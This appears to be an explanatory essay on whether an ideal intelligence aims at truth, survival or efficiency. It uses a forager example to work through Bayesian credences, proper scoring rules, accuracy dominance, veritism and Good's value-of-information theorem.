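# Truth, survival and efficiency: what an ideal intelligence optimises for

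## What it means to call an ideal intelligence truth-seeking

Intelligence has no agreed definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about seventy from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and these differ over what intelligence is for. A few dictionaries connect it with grasping truths and facts. Some psychologists connect it with survival or adapting to an environment, and several AI researchers connect it with reaching goals when time and knowledge are limited. Philosophers had a version of this disagreement long before computers existed, and one old answer is that a mind working as well as it can gets at the truth. If so, an ideal intelligence is a truth-seeking machine, meaning that its final objective is to have accurate beliefs, whether or not they are useful for anything else. An objective here is the quantity that designers,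 a training process or natural selection have shaped a system to make large. Some proposals for truth-seeking AI take this idea more or less literally.

Calling an ideal intelligence truth-seeking conflates two claims. The first is that its final objective is truth. The second is that truth is a context-free standard, which ranks agents or beliefs the same way whatever the agents' goals, resource constraints and environment. Neither claim entails the other. For example, a teacher can mark a child's sums right or wrong even if the child only wants to please, so agents can be judged by the same standard without sharing an objective.

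Two agents may both want only truth and still be impossible to rank. Treanor, in *The Proper Work of the Intellect*, starts from William James's observation that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate commandments. An agent could fully satisfy the first by believing everything, or the second by believing nothing. Treanor quotes Wayne Riggs's comparison of two factory inspectors, one who passes a single working widget all year and another who passes 100,000 widgets, 10,000 of them defective. Which inspector did better depends on how much defective widgets matter to the company. Treanor thinks it is a mistake to count beliefs like widgets, and argues that the truth goal is a single goal. But anyone who treats it as two goals needs a way to weight them, and if the weighting comes from the agent's practical interests, the standard is no longer context-free.

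### Truth and usefulness

Both claims depend on what "true" means. Suppose a forager finds an unfamiliar pool and wonders whether she can drink from it. On the correspondence theory, her belief that the water is drinkable is true if the world is as the belief represents it, which here means that the water would not make her ill. Her thirst and hopes don't affect whether the belief is true. Drinkability varies with the drinker, but whether the water is drinkable for a human is the same fact for an observer of any species. A property can therefore be relative to a body without truth being relative to anything. Pragmatic theories instead explain truth through practice. On one version, the truth is whatever inquirers would settle on if they could investigate without limit. On a simpler version, a belief is true if it is useful to hold.

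The simpler version makes the question trivial. If "true" means "useful", the claim about objectives becomes that an ideal intelligence seeks beliefs that serve its purposes, which hardly anyone would deny. The claim about standards fails, because a belief that is useful to one agent may be useless to another. Suppose the forager wrongly thinks the pool is foul, walks on, and so avoids the lion at the water's edge. Whether her mind worked well is a real question only if a useful belief can be false. The correspondence theory allows this, and so does the version about unlimited inquiry, since a belief can be useful now and still not survive further investigation.

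### Credence, utility and fitness

A belief in the everyday sense is all or nothing. Much of the theory of rational agents works instead with credences, which are degrees of belief on the probability scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the forager knows that one pool in five in her district is foul, so that her credence in "this pool is foul" is 0.2. Then she notices scum on the water. Scum covers 90 per cent of foul pools and 30 per cent of clean ones. Bayes' rule gives the credence she should have now, her posterior:

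P(foul | scum) = P(scum | foul) × P(foul) / P(scum)

= (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

Out of 100 pools, 20 are foul and 18 of those have scum, while 80 are clean and 24 of those have scum. So 18 of the 42 scummy pools are foul, or about 0.43. Thirst does not affect the calculation. Anyone with the same starting credence and the same evidence should arrive at 0.43, and scoring rules, which compare credences with the facts, can measure how accurate that credence is.

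Whether she should drink also depends on utility, a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. Suppose drinking clean water is worth 10 to her, drinking foul water −30, and walking on to another pool 0. The expected utility of drinking is the sum of each result's utility multiplied by its probability. If her credence that the water is foul is 0.2, this comes to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so she should drink. At 0.43 it is about −7, so she should walk on. But if she is close to collapse and walking on is worth −50, she should drink even at 0.43, although her evidence and credence are the same.

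Fitness is an organism's expected success at surviving and reproducing, and it is easy to confuse with utility. A forager who leaves the only clean water to a stranger may get what she wants while lowering her fitness, and she need not have any notion of fitness.

### Four ways of being about truth

The claim that intelligence is about truth can mean four things. Suppose a forager comes to a pool that may be foul. If truth is her final goal, she will stay to find out whether it is, even if her waterskin is full and she never plans to return. If truth is a means to her other goals, she will investigate only as far as the answer might change what she does, so with a full waterskin she won't look. Truth may instead be a standard that other people apply to her. A chemist with a test kit can mark her verdict right or wrong whether or not she cared about the truth or benefited from being right.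 Finally, her true beliefs may be a by-product of natural selection. For example, she may have inherited a disgust at scum, which spread because ancestors who had it fell ill less often. The disgust can lead her to true beliefs even if she doesn't want the truth, but it would give her false ones in a valley where harmless algae cover every clean pool.

The figures for the 100 pools show how selection could favour less accurate beliefs. Suppose two foragers have all-or-nothing beliefs. The trusting one believes every pool is clean and is wrong about 20 of them. The squeamish one believes that pools with scum are foul and the rest are clean. She is wrong about 26: the 24 clean pools with scum and the 2 foul pools without it. The trusting forager drinks everywhere, for a total utility of 80 × 10 − 20 × 30 = 200. The squeamish one drinks only at the 58 pools without scum, for a total of 56 ×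 10 − 2 × 30 = 500. She makes more errors but gains much more utility, so selection favours her if fitness rises with utility.

A defender of truth has a good reply to this. A forager whose credences match the frequencies exactly, including 0.43 for scummy pools, and who weighs them against her utilities makes the same choices as the squeamish forager and also totals 500. The errors therefore bring no benefit once credence and utility are separate. But the reply assumes a mind that can keep the two apart and multiply them every time, which may take more effort than it is worth.

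### Truth, survival and efficiency

The classic source for the truth account is Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle divides the reasoning part of the soul into one part that contemplates what cannot be otherwise and another that deliberates about what can, and he concludes that truth is the work of both. He adds that the good state of the deliberating part is truth in agreement with right desire. In his example of an error in deliberation, someone may not know that all heavy water is bad, or may not know that this water is heavy. Either way, the person has missed a truth that matters to the decision to drink it.

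Aristotle only partly supports the claim about standards, because he accepts a context-free standard for one kind of intellectual excellence, philosophic wisdom, but rejects it for another, practical wisdom. He argues that what is healthy or good differs for men and for fishes, while what is white or straight is always the same. He concludes that philosophic wisdom is the same for everybody but practical wisdom varies with the species. He attributes practical wisdom to some of the lower animals, those with foresight about their own lives, but not to Anaxagoras and Thales, who knew remarkable and difficult things but did not know what was good for them.

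The American philosopher W. V. Quine treated the theory of how we ought to form beliefs as a branch of engineering. Wrenn (2006), in *Epistemology as Engineering?*, quotes him calling it "the technology of truth-seeking", or more cautiously of prediction, and describing its norms as a matter of what works for "an ulterior end". These norms apply only to those who have that end. Wrenn points out that what makes a bridge good depends on whether it is for pedestrians or cars. Quine is therefore advising anyone who already wants truth or prediction, and he does not argue in this passage that every ideal intelligence must want either.

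Psychologists came to connect intelligence with truth through marking tests. Thorndike, in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, defined intellect as the power of good responses "from the point of view of truth or fact". Thorndike, Bregman and colleagues, in *The Measurement of Intelligence*, estimated that probably over half of the tests then in use gave credit for truth. They sketched an attractive theory that intellect is the ability to get and use truth, with predictive power as the test of truth. They then backed away from it because people use "intellect" to mean what Pericles and Washington had as well as what Aristotle and Darwin had. (Pericles was also Aristotle's model of practical wisdom.) In any case, an examiner's use of truth as a marking standard does not settle what the person taking the test is trying to achieve.

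The philosopher Patricia Churchland argues bluntly for the survival account. In a passage quoted in The Constructive Curmudgeon's *Naturalism and Truth* (2011), she describes the main job of a nervous system as getting the parts of the body where they should be so that the organism survives; truth "definitely takes the hindmost". McKee's *Our brains evolved to survive, not to find truth* gives a popular version, in which evolution favoured social cohesion over accuracy. Some definitions of intelligence also tie it to survival. Legg and Hutter list the psychologist Anne Anastasi, who defines it as the set of abilities required for survival and advancement in a culture, and the engineer Kevin Warwick, who defines it as the mental ability to sustain successful life.

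Quine thought survival and truth roughly went together, since creatures that keep drawing wrong inductions tend to die before they reproduce. *Evolution and truth*, a post on Evolving Thoughts, quotes his remark and observes that evolution keeps whatever is good enough to compete, which need not be the best. Richard Feldman finds two gaps in the inference from survival to truth. Even if reliable ways of forming beliefs are advantageous, we may not have them, and selection need not favour mainly reliable ways. The survival account also faces Ernst Meumann's complaint, repeated by Lewis Terman, that defining intelligence as general adaptability gives no clue to the value of different kinds of adaptation.

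On the efficiency account, the ideal forager reaches a good enough decision before dark. Two of the definitions that Legg and Hutter collected centre on limits. Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals, and Pei Wang defines it as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter's own definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, doesn't mention limits, but it is similar because it also judges intelligence by success. They treat learning and understanding as implicit in their definition because these help an agent succeed, which makes truth a means to success.

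Some of these views are compatible. Churchland describes what natural selection produced and Thorndike describes how to mark an answer, so they could both be right. The disagreement is over whether truth is the final goal of an ideal mind, and whether a ranking by truth should take priority over one by survival or efficiency.

### Whether truth can be a goal, and why anyone would want it

Stich (1991), in *The Fragmentation of Reason*, doubts that true belief deserves the special value we give it. He imagines a genie who offers to change how we reason so that we have more true beliefs and fewer false ones. We should be tempted only if true belief is valuable in itself or useful for something else, and Stich argues that for most of us it is neither. He assumes that a belief is a brain state, which is true only under some mapping from brain states to possible facts. The usual mapping connects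 the "water" part of the belief that Thales drank water with H2O. Another mapping would connect it with either H2O or a different substance, XYZ, and the belief would then be TRUE* if Thales drank either. Stich argues that we inherited the usual mapping largely by cultural accident, so beliefs that are true under it are not intrinsically desirable, and that some other mapping is bound to pick out beliefs that would serve us better.

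The pool example gives Stich's last step some support. If we map "foul" to "foul or scummy", the squeamish forager's 26 errors fall to 2, the two that made her ill. But this advantage lasts only while her payoffs stay the same. When she is close to collapse, she should drink from a scummy pool, and she then needs a credence about foulness alone. This is a reason to want truth as a means that stays useful when goals change, but not a reason to want it for its own sake, so Stich's challenge stands on that point.

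Jay Rosenberg objects that truth cannot be a goal at all. Chrisman reconstructs his argument, which develops suggestions by Richard Rorty and Donald Davidson, in *The Aim of Belief and the Goal of Truth*. An end can be a genuine goal only if we have a reasonable way to evaluate our methods for reaching it. If truth is independent of what we can find out, no feature of a belief that we can access guarantees that it is true, and we can only check one method against another, as when a viewer checks a propaganda channel against an independent one. If instead calling a belief true adds nothing to holding it, we already count all our beliefs as true, and the goal rules nothing out. Chrisman grants much of this but argues that truth can still be the aim of belief, and so constrain how we form beliefs, even if it is not properly a goal of enquiry.

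The argument also seems to prove too much. The forager has no infallible way to tell that a pool is foul, but nor does she have one to tell that she has reached the next pool. Yet nobody infers that reaching the next pool cannot be her goal. She chooses a path by how likely she thinks it is to lead there, and she can likewise choose a test of the water by how much closer to the facts she expects it to bring her.

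## How belief is scored against truth

Many philosophers think that a belief should be judged by whether it is true, even if the believer has no interest in truth. Their slogan, which Bernard Williams coined in the early 1970s, is that belief aims at truth. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, Williams meant that we assess beliefs as true or false, that believing something is believing it to be true, and that "I believe it" is a qualified way of asserting it. Later writers use the slogan for a single feature that distinguishes belief from other attitudes, which is that a belief is faulty if it is false. For example, a forager can imagine that a foul pool is clean without making a mistake, but she would be mistaken to believe it.

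### Goal, norm or part of what belief is

Engel (2005), in *Truth and the Aim of Belief*, remarks that the slogan "belief aims at truth" can't be literally true, since a belief contains nothing that could take aim. The simplest repair is to say that the believer has the aim. David Velleman at first held that to believe something is to regard it as true with the aim of doing so only if it is true. This would help to explain why people can't believe at will. Williams argued that someone who could acquire a belief at will would know that she could acquire it whether or not it was true, so she could hardly think of the result as something meant to represent reality.

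Owens (2003), in *Does belief have an aim?*, objects that guessing has this kind of aim and believing does not. A quiz contestant can decide that she has thought for long enough and guess, but she can't decide to stop thinking and believe. She can also weigh the aim of guessing right against her other aims, which she can't do when forming a belief. A large reward for believing that today is not sunny gives her a reason to try to believe it, but when she considers whether it is sunny, she can't weigh the money against what she sees through the window. Some defenders of the goal reading reply that the aim of belief does compete with other aims. Thomas Kelly's objection that people form beliefs on matters about which they would rather have none, as when someone overhears how a film ends, seems harder to answer.

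Ralph Wedgwood reads the slogan as a norm instead: a belief is correct if and only if the proposition believed is true. Engel's version is that one ought to believe something only if it is true. He rejects the converse, that one ought to believe whatever is true, because nobody need believe that his garden has 235,451 blades of grass, even if it has. (Engel finally prefers a stronger norm, on which belief aims at knowledge, because a belief that began as a guess may be true by luck.)

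In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) argue that the way people decide what to believe shows that a norm governs belief. If the forager asks herself whether to believe that the pool is clean, she ends up asking whether the pool is clean, and nothing else will settle the matter. In their view, the truth-tracking processes that regulate belief can't explain this alone. If those processes had to be strict enough to shut out every other influence, wishful thinking could never produce a belief, and sometimes it does. If they can be loose enough to let wishful thinking in, they don't explain why only evidence counts when she deliberates. Shah and Velleman conclude that the concept of belief also contains a standard of correctness, which guides people when they use the concept to deliberate. Critics reply that people don't usually follow a norm so reliably just because they recognise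 it.

On both readings, philosophers usually add that the aim is part of what belief is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the aim to the rules of chess, without which nothing would count as a chess move. Wedgwood argues that true beliefs are necessarily correct and false ones necessarily incorrect, and concludes that this standard is part of the essence of belief. The inference from necessity to essence is doubtful. In Kit Fine's example, Socrates necessarily belongs to the set that contains only him, but belonging to that set is not part of what it is to be Socrates.

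If the chess comparison holds, the truth standard applies to every agent that has beliefs, whatever the agent wants, just as the rule for how bishops move applies to a player who is trying to lose. But the rules of chess don't require anyone to play, and the truth standard similarly doesn't determine which questions an agent should take up.

A few philosophers deny that belief aims at truth. Fileva, in *What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?*, imagines being gravely ill and coming to believe that she will recover, partly because she thinks the belief will help. She argues that this belief aims at recovery. Evidence limits what she can rationally believe, since she could not rationally believe that she has already recovered. But that does not make truth her aim, just as someone who takes a walk stays within the law without walking in order to obey it. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms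 of Belief*, denies that belief has its own kind of norm, and traces valid prescriptions about what to believe to more general values, such as moral or personal ones. Both objections cast doubt on whether a false belief is bad because it is false, but a measure of accuracy can score the patient's belief as true or false without settling that question.

### Scores for credences

"Correct if true" suits beliefs that are all or nothing. Wedgwood, in *The Right Thing to Believe*, extends the truth norm to partial beliefs, which need a score because they can be more or less close to the truth. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared difference between the credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The forager's credence that a scummy pool is foul was 0.43, so she scores (1 − 0.43)²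 ≈ 0.32 if the pool is foul and 0.43² ≈ 0.18 if it is clean. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the credence she gave to the actual outcome, which is −ln 0.43 ≈ 0.84 if the pool is foul and −ln 0.57 ≈ 0.56 if it is clean. Both scores are penalties, so lower is better.

Both are also proper scoring rules, on which an agent expects her best score from reporting the credence she actually has. Let q be her actual credence that a claim is true, and p the credence she reports. Her expected Brier penalty is

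q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not contain p, so her report can't change it. The term (p − q)² is never negative and is zero only when p = q, so the expected penalty is lowest there. For the logarithmic score, which is also the usual training loss for language models, the expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the minimum is again at p = q.

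Absolute error, the plain distance between credence and truth, may look more natural than either, but it is not proper. Its expected value is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q)

This is a straight line in p, so its lowest point is at one end. She should report 0 whenever her credence is below one half and 1 whenever it is above. Of the 42 scummy pools in the forager's district, 18 are foul. If she reports 3/7 for each (the exact value of her 0.43), her absolute errors add up to about 20.6. If she claims to be certain that each is clean, they add up to 18. Under the Brier score, the penalties add up to about 10.3 for the honest reports and 18 for the falsely certain ones.

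A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to misreport a belief, but it does not guarantee that the belief is accurate. Another forager, whose credence that a scummy pool is foul is 0.9, also expects her best score from reporting that credence. She expects an average Brier penalty of 0.09 and can discover her error only by checking the pools, where her average penalty over all 42 is about 0.47.

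### Accuracy dominance

Some credences can be faulted without checking the facts. Suppose a forager has a credence of 0.6 that a pool is foul and 0.6 that it is not. Exactly one of these claims is true, so her two Brier penalties add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 either way. Credences of 0.5 in each would give a total penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way, so by switching to them she could be certain of becoming more accurate without learning anything about the pool.

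The philosopher James Joyce generalised this in 1998. He argued that, for a broad class of accuracy measures, any set of credences that breaks the laws of probability can be replaced by a lawful set that is closer to the truth in every possible case. A claim and its negation provide a simple example. The laws require the two credences to add up to 1. If they add up to 1 + d instead, subtracting d/2 from each lowers the total Brier penalty by d²/2, whichever claim is true. In the forager's case d is 0.2, so her penalty falls by 0.02. One can picture her two credences as a point in a square, with the lawful pairs along a diagonal and the two possible states of the pool at its ends. Moving from any point off the diagonal to the nearest point on it brings her closer to both ends.

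Under a proper scoring rule, credences that obey the laws of probability have no such rival. If they did, an agent who held them would expect the rival to score better, which a proper rule does not allow.

An older argument for the same laws is that a bookmaker could sell anyone who broke them a set of bets that guaranteed the bookmaker a profit. That gives a reason only to agents who bet and care about money. Joyce's argument needs no stakes, so it comes closer than most to a context-free standard of rationality, but it does depend on how accuracy is measured. On absolute error, the forager's credences of 0.6 and 0.6 have a total error of 1 whether the claim is true or false, and so do 0.5 and 0.5. No pair of credences in a claim and its negation can beat another in both cases, because a pair's total errors for the two cases always add up to 2. Someone who measured accuracy this way would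 therefore find nothing wrong with the forager's credences. The objection to absolute error, that it rewards exaggeration, does not depend on anyone's practical goals.

### Where proper rules disagree

On a single yes-or-no question, every proper rule gives a better score to a higher credence in the right answer. With three possible answers, proper rules can rank credences differently. Suppose that only the first of three trails leads to water. One forager divides her credence among the trails as (0.5, 0.5, 0) and another as (0.48, 0.26, 0.26).

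| Penalty if the first trail leads to water | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.48, 0.26, 0.26) |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Brier | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The logarithmic score depends only on the credence in the right trail, so 0.5 scores better than 0.48. The Brier score also depends on how the remaining credence is spread across the wrong trails. A credence of 0.5 in one wrong trail adds 0.25 to the penalty, while 0.26 in each of two wrong trails adds about 0.14 together.

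One could argue that only the credence in the right answer should matter, since the other trails are equally dry. With three or more answers, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper rule that meets this condition. But the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. If the third trail had led to water, the forager who gave it a credence of 0 would have received an infinite penalty, which no number of good answers to other questions could offset. This is a reason to choose the Brier score if one confident mistake should not cancel a lifetime of accuracy. The facts about the trails can't settle the choice between the two scores, though the practical consequences of error might settle it for a particular forager.

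The two rules also differ in the dominance argument. Suppose her credences in a claim and its negation are 0.8 and 0.6. Under each rule, some other pairs score better whichever claim is true, but these pairs are not all the same for both rules. Switching to 0.64 and 0.36 improves her logarithmic total whichever claim is true (taking −ln(1 − credence) as the penalty for a false claim). But if the negation is true, the switch worsens her Brier total from 0.80 to 0.82. In this example, some replacements, such as 0.6 and 0.4, improve both totals whichever claim is true.

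### Believing truth and shunning error

All-or-nothing beliefs bring back the problem of weighing William James's two rules, believe truth and shun error. Let a true belief bring a gain of R, a false one a loss of W, and suspended judgement nothing. If the agent's credence in the claim is p, believing it is worth pR − (1 − p)W on average, and this is above zero when

p > W/(R + W)

If truth and error matter equally, the forager should believe whatever is more likely than not. If an error is four times as bad as a truth is good, she should believe something only when her credence in it passes 0.8. Her credence that a scummy pool is clean is 0.57, so on the same evidence she should believe it is clean under the first weighting and suspend judgement under the second.

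Once the company has set its weights, it can use the same sum to work out which of the two factory inspectors did better. There were nine working widgets for every defective one, so the careless inspector did better than the cautious one unless a defective widget costs the company about nine times what a working one earns.

Adding up gains and losses can also require an agent to hold beliefs that she knows contradict each other. If an error is nine times as bad as a truth is good, the threshold for belief is 0.9. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, the agent's credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.99, so she should believe of each ticket that it will lose. She should also believe that one ticket will win, which contradicts her other beliefs taken together. Of her beliefs about particular tickets, 99 are true and one is false, so with her true belief that there will be a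 winner she totals 99R − 9R + R = 91R. If she had believed only that there would be a winner, she would have had R. Engel lists consistency among the norms of belief, as most philosophers would, so a person who scores beliefs this way has to give up either consistency or the scoring.

Credences avoid the contradiction, since it is consistent to give 0.99 to each ticket losing and 1 to some ticket winning. They also need no threshold. But choosing between the Brier and logarithmic scores raises James's problem again, because it partly means deciding how bad a confident error is.

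The weights could come from practical interests. Treanor reports that Riggs considers another source, a deeper intellectual good such as understanding. But in that case truth is no longer the basic intellectual good.

### Veritism and trivial truths

Veritism is the view that truth is the basic good in matters of belief and inquiry. *In Defence of Veritism* (Pritchard, 2021) explains that, on this view, justification and everything else of epistemic value have that value because they promote truth. One objection compares justification to a good coffee machine. If two cups of coffee are identical, it doesn't matter that one came from a bad machine by luck. So if only truth matters, a lucky true belief should be as good as a justified one. Pritchard replies that the comparison fails because a justified belief comes with other true beliefs that support it, while a cup from a good machine doesn't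 come with more cups. Others object that inquirers really want knowledge, because they don't stop when they merely happen to be right. Pritchard replies that inquirers continue in order to check whether they have reached the truth, just as a chef whose goal is delicious food tastes it to find out whether it is delicious.

Trivial truths are a more serious problem. Treanor collects standard examples, including the 323rd entry in the Wichita telephone directory (Alvin Goldman) and the distances between grains of sand in a cubic foot of the Sahara (Ernest Sosa). If all truths count equally, a person who spends his life memorising café menus scores higher than a physicist who works on one hard question and fails. Pritchard imagines two doors, with a deep truth about the universe behind one and the twelfth item on a menu behind the other. According to the objection, a veritist should not care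 which door she opens, yet almost anyone would choose the deep truth.

Neither properness nor Joyce's argument determines how much accuracy about a telephone number should count relative to accuracy about a law of physics. If we multiply the Brier penalty for one claim by a hundred, the total is still a proper score on which incoherent credences are dominated.

In *Veritic Desire*, Pritchard (2021) argues that love of truth itself leads a person to prefer a deep truth to a trivial one, such as what is on a menu, because the deep truth gives her a better grip on the nature of things. He starts from the intellectually virtuous inquirer, who wants truth for its own sake, and takes the basic good to be what such a person seeks. He denies that depth is usefulness, because she would still prefer the deep truth if the trivial one were more useful. He also denies that depth is a separate intellectual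 value, because truth would then not be the only basic one. Nor does he measure depth by how many further truths follow, since a deep truth might yield fewer than a trivial one.

This makes veritism consistent with the choice of doors but doesn't explain it. Anyone who doubts that an ideal mind must prefer cosmology to menus will have the same doubt about Pritchard's virtuous inquirer. He admits that no precise account of depth is available. Without one, we can't be sure that minds with very different senses and concepts would find the same truths deep.

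Treanor replies that veritists should never have counted truths. If there is a set of all truths, it is at least as large as the set of real numbers, so it makes no sense to speak of the proportion anyone believes. Ordinary sentences don't work as units either. "There is precipitation" is true in more circumstances than "it is raining", so it conveys less. If "it is raining" is exactly one truth, "there is precipitation" must be less than one, which is absurd.

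Treanor proposes to measure how closely the world as the agent represents it resembles the actual world. In his example, three robots try to copy a cubic mile around the summit of Chimborazo in Ecuador. One produces something like a deflating football. Another gets the shape of the mountain right but makes it from the wrong kind of rock, with mayonnaise for glaciers and water for air. The third makes a near-perfect copy that is a millimetre too short. The ranking is obvious, but counting properties can't explain it, because each copy shares infinitely many properties with the original and lacks infinitely many others. Treanor thinks beliefs work the same way. A true belief about a telephone number adds very little similarity, and because true and false beliefs both bear on a single goal, James's weights aren't needed.

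The ranking is obvious partly because the robots differ so much. Suppose instead that one robot gets the rock right and the ice wrong, and another does the reverse. A geologist and a glaciologist might disagree about which copy is closer. Treanor needs some properties to count for more because of what the world is like, regardless of the judges' interests. Some metaphysicians believe in such properties, but he grants that there is no good theory of this kind of similarity. He describes what a context-free ranking would have to be but does not yet provide one.

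Another objection to veritism concerns trade-offs. Suppose a stranger will show the forager an accurate map of every pool if she first gets herself to believe, against all her evidence, that the moon is made of ice. She would gain hundreds of true beliefs for one false one. If the point of belief is to have as much truth as possible, this irrational belief looks justified. Gélineau (2025), in *The true, the good and the justified*, discusses this kind of objection, which Selim Berker has pressed, and thinks it relies on a mistaken analogy with ethics. One can explain justification by its tendency to lead to truth without holding that people should promote true beliefs in the way that, on some moral theories, they should promote welfare. This reply fits the scoring rules well, since scoring credences against the facts doesn't imply that anyone should try to raise the total. On Gélineau's view,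 the value of truth accounts for only some of the norms of belief, and others come from the proper working of the mechanisms that form and revise beliefs.

### Idealisations that are known to be false

Catherine Elgin thinks that epistemologists overrate truth. As Pritchard describes her position, the basic good is understanding, and falsehoods can be essential to it, as they often are in science. The ideal gas model, for example, assumes that molecules take up no space and don't attract each other. Physicists know that no real gas is like this, but the model makes it easy to see that halving a gas's volume at the same temperature doubles its pressure because the molecules hit each bit of wall twice as often. That explanation would be hard to find in a true description of every molecule.

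A veritist can reply that the physicist doesn't believe the false part. Her credence that molecules take up no space is 0, which is a perfect score for a false claim. She believes that a thin gas behaves almost as if they took up none, which is true. This seems right about her beliefs. But the model is also a good representation, although it resembles the gas less than the molecule-by-molecule description does. A similarity measure such as Treanor's would rank the longer description higher, while a person who wanted to understand the pressure would choose the model. So Elgin has a strong case that an ideal mind needs more than accurate representations, but a weaker one that accuracy is the wrong test of a belief.

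How good an idealisation is depends on what someone wants to explain. The ideal gas model works poorly for steam about to condense, because it ignores the attraction between molecules, which matters at that point. But its error for a given gas at a given pressure is the same for everyone, and a physicist needs to know roughly how large that error is before she can trust the model.

### How much of the standard is context-free

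If one agent is at least as accurate as another on every yes-or-no question, and more accurate on at least one, she is more accurate overall, whatever either of them wants or needs. Credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation are also flawed regardless of context, provided that the measure of accuracy is proper. All proper measures give the best score to an agent with a credence of 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood.

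One real agent seldom knows more than another on every question. A physicist may know more about gases than a menu collector but less about menus. To rank them, someone has to choose a scoring rule, a list of questions and a weight for each question. If the agents' beliefs are all or nothing, someone also has to choose a penalty for error. Treanor hopes that the structure of the world will determine the weights, and Pritchard hopes that the love of truth will, but neither has shown how. Until someone does, scoring beliefs by their truth sets the same maximum for every intelligence but leaves most comparisons between limited minds undecided.

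## When accurate belief serves other goals and when it costs

An agent that doesn't value truth for its own sake may still want the truth, because accurate beliefs usually help it get other things. In 1967 the British mathematician I. J. Good proved a theorem about agents that update by Bayes' rule and always choose the act with the highest expected utility. If such an agent can look at some evidence before choosing, without giving anything up to do so, then looking never lowers its expected utility, whatever its goals are.

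### Good's theorem

Good was answering a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains it with Ayer's example of a racehorse called Eclipse. A gambler can calculate the probability that Eclipse will win given only that the champion jockey is riding, or given everything she knows about the race. Since both calculations may be correct, Ayer asked why she should prefer to bet on the one that uses more evidence.

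Suppose a neighbour offers the forager a bet that pays her 10 if she wins and costs her 8 if she loses, and her credence that she will win is 0.4. The expected utility of betting is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 8 = −0.8. Declining is worth 0, so she should decline. Now suppose she can first run a test that shows for certain whether she would win. She will bet if the result is good and decline if it is bad, so her expected utility becomes 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. The value of information is the amount by which having it raises expected utility, so this test is worth 4 to her. She should run it if it is free and refuse it if it costs 5.

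An imperfect test is worth less. If the forager is offered 100 such bets, 40 would win and 60 would lose, and a test that is right 80 per cent of the time gives a good result for 32 of the winners and 12 of the losers. Betting on only those 44 gains her 32 × 10 − 12 × 8 = 224, an average of 2.24 per bet offered. A test that is right 54 per cent of the time is worth nothing to her. A good result raises her credence only to 0.439, and she needs more than 8/18, or about 0.444, before the bet is worth taking, so she would decline whatever the result. The test would still make her beliefs slightly more accurate, reducing her expected Brier penalty from 0.240 to 0.239, so a truth-seeking machine would run it.

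Good's proof generalises the example. Without the evidence, the agent has to pick one act for every possible result. With it, she can pick a different act for each result e, and each pick is at least as good, by her credences at that point, as the act she would have chosen blind. This remains true when she averages over the results:

Σ P(e) × max EU(act | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(act | e)

The left side is the expected utility of looking and then choosing, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. They are equal only if the same act is best whatever the result. The theorem concerns expectations, so looking can still turn out badly. In 12 of the 100 bets, the forager takes a loss that she would have avoided without the 80 per cent test.

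Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to evidence that leaves the agent uncertain what she has observed, such as a glimpse in poor light. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows that the theorem assumes very little about how she learns. In essence, she must trust the coming change, so that her present credence equals the average of the credences she expects to end up with. The 80 per cent test meets this condition. It will move the forager's credence to about 0.73 with probability 0.44 and to about 0.14 with probability 0.56. Weighted by those probabilities, the two credences average 0.4. Skyrms also reports that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages that he never published. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, which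 Torsell thinks later writers neglected.

### Costs, and minds that mishandle evidence

Each of the theorem's assumptions can fail. One is that the evidence is free, and Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* takes "free" to exclude costs in money, time and missed opportunities. Hardly any real evidence is free in this sense, since even a glance takes time and thinking about the evidence takes effort.

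Gathering the information must also leave everything else unchanged. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, tells Abbott he knows it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. Lighting the match showed that it was dry but also used it up. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the example of a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She can read a plot summary first, but it would spoil the novel, so she reasonably prefers to choose without it. One could count the lost suspense as a cost, in which case the summary was not free.

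The agent must be certain that she will handle the evidence well. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor's mindworm to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, and a compulsive loser who updates correctly but then picks the worst act available. *Overconfidence and Prejudice* (2019) models a more familiar failure, in which a man never lowers his inflated opinion of himself. As feedback on his performance becomes clearer, he can no longer blame bad luck for his lack of recognition, so he concludes that he suffers from discrimination, and his beliefs about other groups become more biased. In this model, better evidence about one question makes him less accurate about others because he adjusts his other beliefs to fit a false one that he never revises.

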